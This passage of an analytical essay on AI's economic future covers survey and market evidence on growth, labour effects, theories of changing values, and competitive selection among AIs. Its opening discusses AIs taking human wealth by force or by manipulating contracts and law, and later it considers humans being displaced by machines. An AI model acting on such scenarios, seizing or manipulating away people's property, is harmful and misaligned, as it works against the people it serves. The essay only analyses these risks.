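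One reply is that weak people keep their property today. A frail pensioner can't fight off a burglar, but the police will act on her behalf, and most people want a legal system that protects her. AIs that traded with one another would also need reliable contracts, and seizing human wealth might make every other owner nervous. These are good reasons to expect some stability, but they don't guarantee it. European colonists kept firm property rights among themselves while taking land from the peoples they conquered. AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not ours, especially if they gained little from trading with us.

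Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. Ordinary people might keep enough destructive power to demand a say in how laws are written and wealth is shared. They give engineered viruses as an example of a threat that AI could enable many people to make. This would be an alarming way to secure an income. A critic who commented on their essay also noted that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, and would threaten a state less the more it ran on machines. The same threat would give such a state a reason to want fewer people around.

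AIs might not need force to take human wealth. They could get it legally, through persuasive advertising, complicated contracts and lobbying to change the law. Another commenter on Beren's essay made part of this point, noting that people are inconsistent and easily talked into bad deals.

The most promising reply came from a reader who thought people would probably keep most of the capital, provided there was no violence and developers could build competitive AIs that reliably served their owners. Such AIs would manage companies honestly, find the new investments that Beren expects people to miss, and warn their owners about bad contracts. Ownership would then protect people who started with capital, but those who started with none would still depend on taxes and transfers from governments that no longer needed their work.

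## What experts, markets and current data indicate

Growth models show what would follow from their assumptions. Expert forecasts, interest rates on long-term bonds, and AI's effects on output and jobs so far can help us judge how plausible those assumptions are. Most experts expect American growth to stay within its historical range even if AI becomes extremely capable, and bond prices suggest that few investors are confident of explosive growth.

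### The Forecasting Research Institute study

In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. A small fraction of the 4,866 experts they invited took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate.

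The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030, close to the recent rate of 2.4% and a little above most official forecasts of around 2%. Economists also expected growth of about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s.

They did not arrive at these forecasts by dismissing AI. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

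- **Slow progress.** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is roughly where it stood in late 2026. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could drive them.
- **Rapid progress.** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper, and can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do household and factory work faster and more reliably than most people.

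A capability counted only if using it cost no more than paying a human professional, so the rapid scenario comes close to machine intelligence. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
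|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, overall forecast | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth, if progress is rapid | | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, overall forecast | 62.6% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation, if progress is rapid | | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the top tenth, overall forecast | 71.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
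| Wealth held by the top tenth, if progress is rapid | | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

AI accounts for only part of the fall in participation. Economists expected participation to drop to 59.2% even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining gap of about 4 percentage points equals roughly ten million people.

Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the labour share from 55% to 45% by 2050. Their growth forecasts for rapid progress imply an economy 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but they expected the median household's income to be only 7% higher. So they thought most of the extra output would go to other people.

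Karger and colleagues see historical parallels for the forecasts of economic growth, labor force participation and wealth. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the top tenth of American households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by the time it takes to put a technology to use. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, a limited supply of chips, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. Some thought that very rapid progress might reduce growth by causing social unrest, large numbers of people to leave work, or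 a catastrophe.

Opinions vary widely around the medians. In a scenario of rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, and a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more.

### Whether respondents took the rapid scenario literally

A forecast of 3.5% growth is surprisingly low for an economy that has had twenty years to adopt machines that outperform people at most work. Growth is about ten times as fast in the models of full automation.

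Some of the other answers also seem to describe a milder scenario. Economists expected about a fifth of the labour force to be in white-collar jobs in 2050, the same as today, even though AI would have been able to do those jobs for two decades by then. Superforecasters expected people to use generative AI in only a third of working hours. When economists predicted which occupations would grow by 2030, rapid progress hardly changed their rankings.

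The survey's design may have encouraged caution. Respondents entered their forecasts beside a chart of past values, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have anchored their forecasts to history. The researchers also asked experts to check any growth forecast above 30% for typing errors, but did not require them to change it. Together, these checks and the removal of inconsistent forecasts made little difference, lowering AI experts' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.7%.

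The wording also left room for interpretation, because respondents had to choose the description that would best match the world, even if some details turned out wrong. The instructions also warned that regulation or social norms could delay the use of AI. Judging by their written reasons, people who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This makes low growth in 2030 quite reasonable, but it explains low growth in 2050 less well.

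About a quarter of the economists seem to have taken the scenario more literally. They expected growth of at least 5% a year up to 2030 if progress was rapid. Their median forecast was that participation would fall to 47% by 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists.

The public's answers suggest that people don't automatically connect their views on AI with their views on growth. Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly, and the public's median was 2.4% for the years to 2030. Korinek and co-authors asked Americans only about AI and calculated growth of 5.3% from their answers.

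### Company leaders and published estimates

Leaders of AI companies expect much larger changes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas, citing a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, note that double-digit growth forecasts are common among AI insiders. Amodei has also said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists in the survey expected unemployment of 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress.

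These leaders see new systems before anyone else, so their views on what AI will be able to do deserve weight. They have no similar advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or building firms will change, and they benefit when investors expect a boom. The AI experts in the survey, about half of whom work in the industry, were much more moderate.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), an extended version of the compendium, compares fourteen published estimates. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Much of this range comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will affect.

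The lowest estimate is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that automation cuts labour costs by 27% on each automated task. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade.

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek use similar arithmetic but assume that AI makes all cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so overall productivity rises by 18% in ten years. They then add a percentage point of growth a year from faster innovation.

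The two highest figures are model results more than forecasts. Korinek and Suh get 18% growth by assuming full automation within twenty years, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30% for 2035 with its default settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he does not expect growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years.

Many of the low estimates are based on what AI could do in 2023, and several leave out robots or new products. These estimates cover the effect of early chatbots and similar tools, while the highest ones are for an economy in which machines do most or all of the work, so averaging the two would not give a sensible forecast for either case.

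Cunningham concluded from his comparison that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. More than four-fifths of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for only 0.3%.

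This is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The median economist thought rapid progress would add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% would therefore change the overall forecast by less than 0.1 points, so disagreement about that probability could hardly affect the overall forecast. The result may partly reflect respondents' failure to fully imagine the rapid scenario. Respondents may also have pictured quite different machines from the same description, which the method would count as disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge this last problem but think its effect was small.

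### The argument from interest rates

Investors have a stronger reason than survey respondents to think carefully, because they lose money if they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates therefore show whether markets expect AI to transform the world. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices reflect what investors know. Halperin later worked on the Forecasting Research Institute study.

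People have little reason to save today if they expect to be very rich in twenty years, and even less if they expect everyone to be dead by then. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise if people expect either outcome. Share prices are harder to interpret because AI could enrich some companies and ruin others, and extinction would make all shares worthless.

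The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 1.5% a year gives an interest rate of 2.5%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add 5 percentage points.

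Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and periods and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Their evidence on extinction is more limited and includes studies in which people who expected to die sooner, or who feared nuclear war, saved less.

At the time of the paper, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% a year. By late 2025 they yielded about 2.5%. Both rates are far below what the formula gives for explosive growth.

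But the formula assumes that people are sure what will happen, and uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that in thirty years either they will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters or nobody will be alive to spend it. A bond that pays out then is worth about 20% less to them, which raises the yearly interest rate over those thirty years by only 0.7 percentage points. A 10% chance raises it by less than 0.4 points, and even a 50% chance by only 2.3.

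Real rates of 2.5% are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years, but investors could still take both possibilities seriously. Real rates rose by one percentage point between early 2023 and late 2025, about as much as they would have if investors' estimate of the chance had gone from zero to 26%. Heavier government borrowing and central banks' sales of bonds could also explain the rise.

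In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at shorter periods, which makes such other causes less of a problem. They found that long-term rates mostly fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. On the theory above, this means investors came to see very fast growth or extinction as less likely. They may have found the new models disappointing, but the number of releases was small.

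A more basic objection is that fast growth need not make savers feel rich. People who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. If only a few owners expect to gain, everyone else's saving could outweigh the owners' spending. This objection is weaker once the boom begins, because nobody would lend at 2.5% when a new factory earned 50%. A thirty-year bond bought today would cover many of the boom years, so investors who saw the boom coming should demand a higher rate now.

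It is also hard to profit from disagreeing with the market. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but may wait many years for other investors to agree, and nobody could spend the winnings after human extinction. Pension funds and insurers hold many of these bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever they believe about AI. A small group of investors who were right about AI might therefore have little effect on prices.

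### What AI has done to output so far

American statistics do not yet show a clear effect from AI. In the five years to 2025, output per hour of work in American business grew by 1.9% a year, according to the baseline figures in Karger and colleagues. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, was 1.0% a year. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity.

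AI's contribution would have been hard to see in any case. By one estimate, people used generative AI in about 3.4% of working hours in 2024. If it made those hours 30% more productive, total output per hour would be about 1% higher. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The statistics can also mislead while firms are still adapting. If a company spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its procedures, those working hours produce nothing that the national accounts count, so its productivity seems to fall. When the gains come later, they look larger than they are. Building data centres, by contrast, raises GDP immediately, whether or not anyone finds a good use for them.

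Studies of particular workers find larger effects. In one that Cunningham summarizes, employees with an AI assistant were 14% more productive after a month and about 25% more productive after three. Such gains may add much less to a firm's total output if other parts of its work limit what it can produce.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing workers, it might show first among beginners, who often get the routine tasks. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. They found only limited effects on older workers and in less exposed fields.

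The timing fits AI, but other causes are possible. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not concentrated in the firms that had adopted AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Davis (2026), cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages there had not fallen.

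Gimbel and co-authors (2025) found that the overall mix of occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, was broadly stable. Karger and colleagues conclude from these studies that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but that its effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Even if AI explains the whole American gap, that gap only compares young people in exposed jobs with other workers, so it could widen while total employment rose. Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the figures partly measure employers' forecasts.

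### Why partial automation is a poor guide to full automation

All of this evidence comes from economies in which people still do nearly all the work. In Hanson's model, wages rise and growth hardly changes while machines do a small share of jobs, but once machines do every job, wages fall and the economy grows ten times as fast. In the early years, productivity would rise slightly and a few groups of workers would lose out. This roughly matches current data, but the early years would look the same if automation were going to stop halfway.

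The gap in the evidence affects forecasters and investors too. Some economists cite the slow spread of electricity, but people had to install electricity and work with it, whereas machine intelligence could do much of its own installation. Investors can price a thirty-year bond, but they have no record of how bonds behave in an economy where workers can be manufactured.

More data will help forecast growth while economies still need human workers. If AI takes over more tasks and output per hour keeps growing by about 2% a year, the case that slow adoption and weak links limit growth will get stronger. If productivity growth speeds up before machines can do most jobs, the modest forecasts for 2030 will look too low. Neither result would show how fast an economy grows when it no longer needs human workers, because no economy has reached that point.

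## How values changed in earlier economic transitions

Values changed a great deal in both earlier economic transitions, when people took up farming and when they began to burn coal and oil. Three hundred years ago, most people lived in societies that accepted slavery and expected commoners to obey kings, whereas most now live in societies that reject slavery and at least profess equality. If new ways of making a living caused these changes, machine intelligence might cause another just as large, whatever goals the machines had.

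### Morris's three value systems

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues that how a society gets its energy largely determines what its members value. Foragers gather wild plants and hunt wild animals, farmers live off domesticated ones, and industrial societies add coal, oil and gas. Morris compares only attitudes to violence and hierarchy, though he suspects most other values would show a similar pattern. The last row of the table gives rough estimates from a LessWrong review with the same title as the book.

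| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic hierarchy | Mostly reject it | Accept it | Mostly reject it |
| Men's authority over women | Some | Strong | Mostly reject it |
| Violence | Quite tolerant | Less tolerant | Very intolerant |
| Share of people who die by violence | 10% | 5% | 0.7% |

Foragers capture about 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories of energy per person a day, according to a review by Andrew Neather reposted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. They move often, so they can't accumulate many possessions, but they also work to stay equal. The !Kung San of southern Africa mock or shun anyone who claims authority, and in extreme cases exile them, according to a summary of Morris's evidence by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one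 person owns everything), averages 0.25 in forager societies and is higher in both later kinds of society.

Morris explains the farmers' values in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*. Farming societies needed someone to organise irrigation, roads and ports, and those run from the top down did this best. Large landowners needed workers, but their farms produced too little surplus to attract free people with wages, so they used force. The average number of children per woman rose from a little over four to nearly seven, and settled life brought far more threshing, grinding and cleaning, so most women spent their adult lives in or near the house. People came to see these arrangements as right. Aristotle, for example, thought slavery was natural.

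Once economies industrialized, countries that let women, Jews and the poor take a full part in them gained workers, investors and customers. But Morris doesn't think coal made democracy inevitable. The Nazi and Soviet governments tried to run industrial societies from the top down, and nobody knew in advance which system would do better. In his view, energy determines the advantages and drawbacks of each choice, and people find out later whether they chose well.

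Competition drives changes in values. A society whose values suit its economy tends to outgrow its neighbours, conquer them or be copied by them. In the first transition, much of the change happened because farmers replaced foragers. Farmers had more children and spread into foragers' land, and Morris estimates that only 10–20% of British ancestry comes from the islands' pre-farming population. Forager values vanished from Britain largely because farmers' descendants outnumbered those of foragers.

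### How well the theory holds up

The figures for violence among foragers are uncertain. In a band of a dozen people where 10% of deaths were violent, there would be about one killing every 25 years, so a visiting anthropologist could easily miss it. Archaeologists work from bones, but many ways of killing leave no mark on the skeleton, and a broken forearm may or may not be an injury from fending off an axe. Cold Takes' *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* adds that the highest rates of violent death mostly come from stateless societies that were not nomadic foragers. The evidence that violence has fallen since farming times seems fairly strong, but it is less clear that violence fell in the earlier shift from foraging to farming.

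Other critics object to sorting nearly everyone who ever lived into three types. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, describes the replies printed in Morris's book. The classicist Richard Seaford argued that classical Athens contradicts the model for farmers and is more than a minor variation on it. The historian Jonathan Spence found the account bland, with no sense of what it was like to live in any of these societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much simplification a problem needs. He readily points out that Athens and Sparta, both farming societies, differed widely in their politics and treatment of women.

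Seaford also accused Morris of assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so of presenting the outlook of modern capitalism as a law of history. Morris does assume this more than he shows it. But farmers on different continents, with hardly any contact, developed similar hierarchies, which is hard to explain unless something about farming pushed them that way.

Morris writes that he arrived in Kenya with the egalitarian values of an English graduate student but ended up paying local women to fetch his water and cook. He took this to show that a farming society requires farming values. Pitetti's own objection is that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had relied on poorly paid labour in both places but could see it only in Kenya. If that is right, a single economy can support different values in different places, depending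 on who does the work and who benefits.

The end of slavery is a useful test of whether economics or ideas change values, because Morris can explain it with little reference to moral argument. In his account, factories could pay wages high enough to attract free workers, and slaves made poor customers. A reader of the LessWrong review objected that medieval Europe had largely given up slavery long before it had factories. Religious campaigners later took about fifty years to turn England from a heavy promoter of slavery into a country that hunted slavers. The reviewer partly conceded and suggested a comparison, though nobody in the discussion had the data to make it. If economics matters most, slavery should have begun and ended at similar stages of development in places that had no contact with one another. If ideas matter most, it should have ended at about the same time in connected places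 with different economies.

Wiblin offered Morris a rival theory, in which fossil fuels made people rich enough to spend time on moral questions and act on their conclusions. Morris said this could well be right and called it the same theory as his own, since energy is the ultimate cause in both. That seems to understate the difference. People who rejected slavery because it had become unprofitable might accept it again if it became profitable, but if they rejected it because they had the leisure to see what was wrong with it, their conclusion could outlast the economy that made it possible. Morris thinks historians do not yet have a method for telling these explanations apart.

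### Hanson's forager and farmer attitudes

Hanson agrees that farming changed people's values but gives a different account of what industry did. People evolved as foragers, so forager attitudes come more easily to them. Farming communities used religion, shame and strong pressure to conform to make people accept drudgery, obedience and strict sexual rules. These pressures work best on people who fear hunger, so as people get richer they drift back toward forager attitudes, with more leisure and travel, looser sexual rules, less religion and more equality.

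Both accounts explain why rich countries have become more egalitarian, but neither easily fits all the evidence. If Morris is right that foragers tolerated violence, Hanson has to explain why rich people tolerate less of it than farmers did. He also has to explain why office workers take orders all day, which few foragers would have put up with. Morris has to show that each new freedom made a country more productive, which is plausible for women's employment but less so for gay marriage.

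The two accounts also lead to different forecasts. If machine intelligence made most people poor, Hanson's account implies that farmer attitudes would return. Morris's theory implies that people's attitudes would depend on which ones made a machine economy productive.

### What surveys show about wealth and values

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked representative samples of people in more than a hundred countries about family, religion, work and politics. People in rich countries tend to give similar answers to people in other rich countries, and the same is true of poor countries, which fits both accounts. But both accounts also seem to imply that countries should become more alike as they all get richer, and the survey shows that they have become less alike.

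The survey asked the same 40 questions about values in every round up to 2022. Across the 76 countries surveyed at least twice, national averages moved apart on 27 of these questions, most of all on those about individual freedom and obedience. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified, and grew by 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the first Australian survey to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

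Wealth alone does not explain this. Canada and Hong Kong had about the same income per person in 2000, and it had roughly doubled in both by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. In Europe, richer countries hold more distinctive values than poorer ones, but the survey shows no clear link in Asia and Africa. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values.

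Most of the divergence happened before the 2010s, so it may have been temporary, with some countries changing sooner than others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 rules of everyday behaviour, also provides some evidence of a common direction of change. But forty years of growth have not produced a single set of industrial values. Different societies might therefore also respond differently to machine intelligence, unless it gave some of them such an advantage that the rest had to copy them or disappear.

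### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has developed a gloomier theory, which he explains in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. The theory starts from the idea that people's great advantage over other animals is their ability to copy one another. Useful habits spread and harmful ones die out, much as genes do.

This works well for anything that one person can change alone, such as which tools to use. But a whole society shares its norms about marriage, schooling or the sale of organs, and usually stops individuals from trying alternatives. Such norms can improve only if entire cultures differ and some do better than others. Hanson compares them to the features that define a species, and to the culture of a company. An employee can't ignore the company's rules about paperwork, so bad rules tend to disappear when badly run companies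 close. He says in *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, that most innovation in industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms improving.

For shared norms to stay useful, then, there must be many different cultures, the bad ones must fail, and change must be slow enough for this sorting to keep up. Hanson thinks the world met all three conditions in 1700 and now meets none of them:

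- **Variety.** In 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. Governments merged them into one or two hundred nations, often by force, and over the past century the world's elites have come to share much the same outlook.
- **Selection.** A village that adopted harmful customs in 1700 could easily be wiped out by famine, disease or war. Today's cultures are rich, healthy and mostly at peace, so they can go wrong for a long time before they suffer for it.
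- **Speed.** The world economy now doubles about fifty times as fast as it did before industry, so norms have to adapt that much faster. Norms themselves also change faster, because since about 1900 activists and youth movements have set out to change them, usually for reasons unrelated to whether the result will last.

Hanson calls any change "drift" if neither selection nor an evolved response to circumstances explains it. One such change might do no harm, but he expects the combined effect of a thousand to be bad.

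His main evidence is low fertility. He counts about half a dozen cultural trends that discourage people from having children, and thinks it suspicious that they all have the same effect. He expects innovation to nearly stop once the population shrinks. Our civilisation would then decline as Rome did, and religious groups with many children would take its place. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), whose numbers double about every twenty years. He doubts these groups would keep the open inquiry he values most.

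This forecast requires the Amish to grow quickly for a very long time and keep their children in the faith throughout. There are about 400,000 Amish. If they doubled every twenty years, they would number 410 million after two centuries and would need nearly three centuries to match today's world population. The *Mayflower* Puritans were also an insular group with large families, and hardly any of their descendants live as Puritans. Those descendants make up a tenth of Americans, according to an estimate mentioned in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer's follow-up essay.

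### Objections to the drift theory

The survey results show that countries have moved apart on divorce, abortion and raising children, which raises doubts about the loss of variety. Hanson says that modern people celebrate differences in food and festivals while agreeing on everything important, but these subjects are important by his own standard. Even so, a hundred national cultures are far fewer than hundreds of thousands of village ones. Birth rates have also fallen in South Korea and Iran as well as in Sweden, so countries that disagree in surveys can still make the same mistake, if falling birth rates are a mistake.

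Morris argues that competition still selects among countries' values. When Wiblin suggested that a rich country could now adopt unproductive values without anyone invading it, Morris replied that countries still compete through trade and alliances, and that people copy others whom they see living better. This competition is real, but it rewards wealth and power within a few decades, so it may do little to correct a norm whose harms take a century to appear, as those of low fertility might.

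It is also unclear whether the changes are drift. Hanson allows that people may have evolved to behave differently when they are rich, and his account of forager attitudes describes such a response. If so, many of the past century's changes followed that evolved pattern, which would largely explain why several trends point the same way. The changes could still be harmful, because a response that evolved in small bands might work badly in cities with contraception.

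The link from population to innovation is also uncertain. It comes from a growth model by Charles Jones, who says its results are "not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd, whom *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, thinks universities and research laboratories have made progress less dependent on the number of people, and that ten billion are enough. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrived before the decline went too far, but he doubts it will. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt harder to defend. But even if machines replaced the missing researchers, they would not repair the process that is supposed to keep norms useful.

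A deeper objection is that "maladaptive" does not mean "bad". In this theory, an adaptive norm is one that helps its culture survive and spread. By Morris's account, slavery was adaptive for thousands of years. Someone who prefers a free society with few children to an enslaved one with many makes no factual mistake. Hanson answers that a value survives only if a lasting culture holds it, so people should choose the few things they care about most and combine them with habits that survive. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Hanson concedes that survival is a means and that people must choose the ends on other grounds.

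Many people approve of these changes. Hardly anyone wants slavery back, and many women are glad to have had fewer children than their great-grandmothers. Hanson distrusts this approval because the winners of a cultural fight always celebrate the result. He has a point, since people raised under the other outcome would probably have approved of that instead. Morris says he would have held roughly medieval values if he had lived in the Middle Ages. Approval counts for more when people can give reasons that would have moved the losing side. Opponents of slavery could often do this, for instance by appealing to a religion they shared with slave owners.

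Perhaps the deepest values never changed, though people have understood them in enormously different ways. According to Kasabov's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which has the same title as the book, Morris himself thinks every culture cares about fairness, justice, preventing harm and the sacred. To a forager, fairness meant treating everyone the same, whereas to a farmer it meant treating a king as a king and a slave as a slave. A future society could also keep fairness in this abstract sense and still horrify us.

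### Change among humans, and change beyond them

Values have changed enormously in the past without any AI, and Morris expects them to keep changing. He thinks the values we hold dearest will probably stop being useful "at some point fairly soon". He told Wiblin in 2022 that nobody knew whether democratic or authoritarian governments would make better use of AI.

But every past change took place among humans. Farmers and factory workers had the same bodies and emotions as foragers, loved their children and depended on other people, which may be why every culture has some concern for fairness. Garfinkel pointed out that machines need not share any of these traits. The closest precedent for humans being replaced by machines is the fate of Britain's foragers. Newcomers with a more productive economy took over most of their land, but even these foragers left some descendants among the newcomers.

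## Arguments from competition, and the worked case of an economy of copied minds

Several writers expect competition to reshape our successors, much as it replaced Britain's foragers with farmers. Where agents differ, pass their traits on to copies or descendants, and compete for resources, a trait that uses resources without helping them compete should become rarer. If leisure or kindness is such a trait, it will decline even if everyone values it. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

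### How fast an advantage adds up

Suppose that 1% of an economy belongs to a group that gives up something other people enjoy and reinvests what it saves. After t years,

group's wealth / everyone else's wealth = starting ratio × e^(d × t)

where d is the difference between the two growth rates. If the group's growth rate is a tenth higher, it gains about 7% on everyone else each time their wealth doubles, and owns half of the economy after 66 doublings. If its growth rate is twice as high, it needs fewer than seven.

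| Everyone else's wealth doubles every | Time to go from 1% to 50%, growing a tenth faster | Growing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about today's rate) | 1,500 years | 150 years |
| 18 months | 100 years | 10 years |
| 1 month | 5½ years | 7 months |

Competition therefore works much faster in an explosive economy. But by the estimates given earlier, sunlight leaves room for only about 42 more doublings of energy use, twelve on Earth and thirty in space, which is well short of 66. If output grew in step with energy use, the group growing a tenth faster would own only about 16% of the economy when the energy ran out. Until then, everyone else would get richer even as their share of the economy shrank. They would start to become poorer only once growth stopped and one group's gain became another's loss.

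Assadi gives a related reason why competition seems weak now. Technology changes too quickly for a practice suited to one level of it to spread before the next arrives. He expects selection to become stronger again if technology stops improving and income per person falls back toward subsistence. The argument from competition is therefore more convincing for the distant future than for this century, unless some groups have a very large advantage.

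### What might be lost

Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what would disappear if such competition went on long enough. He imagined uploads, which Hanson calls ems, competing in a free market, and in one scenario they do nothing but work. People may have evolved to enjoy humour, dancing and art partly because these advertise a good mind, as a peacock's tail advertises a healthy bird. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting an inspector test them, would have less use for such displays.

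In his bleaker scenario, uploads replace one mental function after another with more efficient standard parts, until a rich and complicated economy contains nobody who is conscious, as in I. J. Good's empty world. Competition would tend to preserve consciousness if it does something useful in a mind, but nobody knows whether it does.

The best-known name for the problem is Moloch, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he describes a thousand fish farms on one lake, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every farm has one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Soon they switch theirs off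 too. Alexander's summary, reproduced on LessWrong, is that when people can gain an advantage by sacrificing some value, those who make the sacrifice prosper and those who refuse die out.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic because it assumes that people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. That much concern for others would not save the lake by itself. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so he would leave it on only if he cared about their losses nearly a third as much as his own. But a little concern for others could be enough to make farmers vote for an inspector, which would cost each of them much less.

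Hanson worked out an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists spread from star to star, and since nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, whoever gets there first keeps it. Suppose that colonies at the front usually had several surviving offspring colonies each. Some colonists could then accept fewer surviving offspring in order to travel faster, pull ahead of the rest and become the new front. This continues until, on average, only one of the ships launched by each colony at the front survives to found another colony.

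Nearly everything the leading colonies produce therefore goes into ships, and especially into making them tough. If one plain ship in a trillion survives the trip and the danger is the same along the whole route, doubling a ship's toughness raises its chance of survival to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

Hanson assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, act independently, and travel for long enough that selection determines what the leaders do, but he acknowledged that other assumptions would also be reasonable. *Space races* points out that settlers who travelled very far in each jump would pass through few generations, so selection would have fewer chances to act. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that what our descendants are like will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

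### Selection among AIs

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. Web browsers, for example, meet them because developers keep revising browsers and imitating the popular ones.

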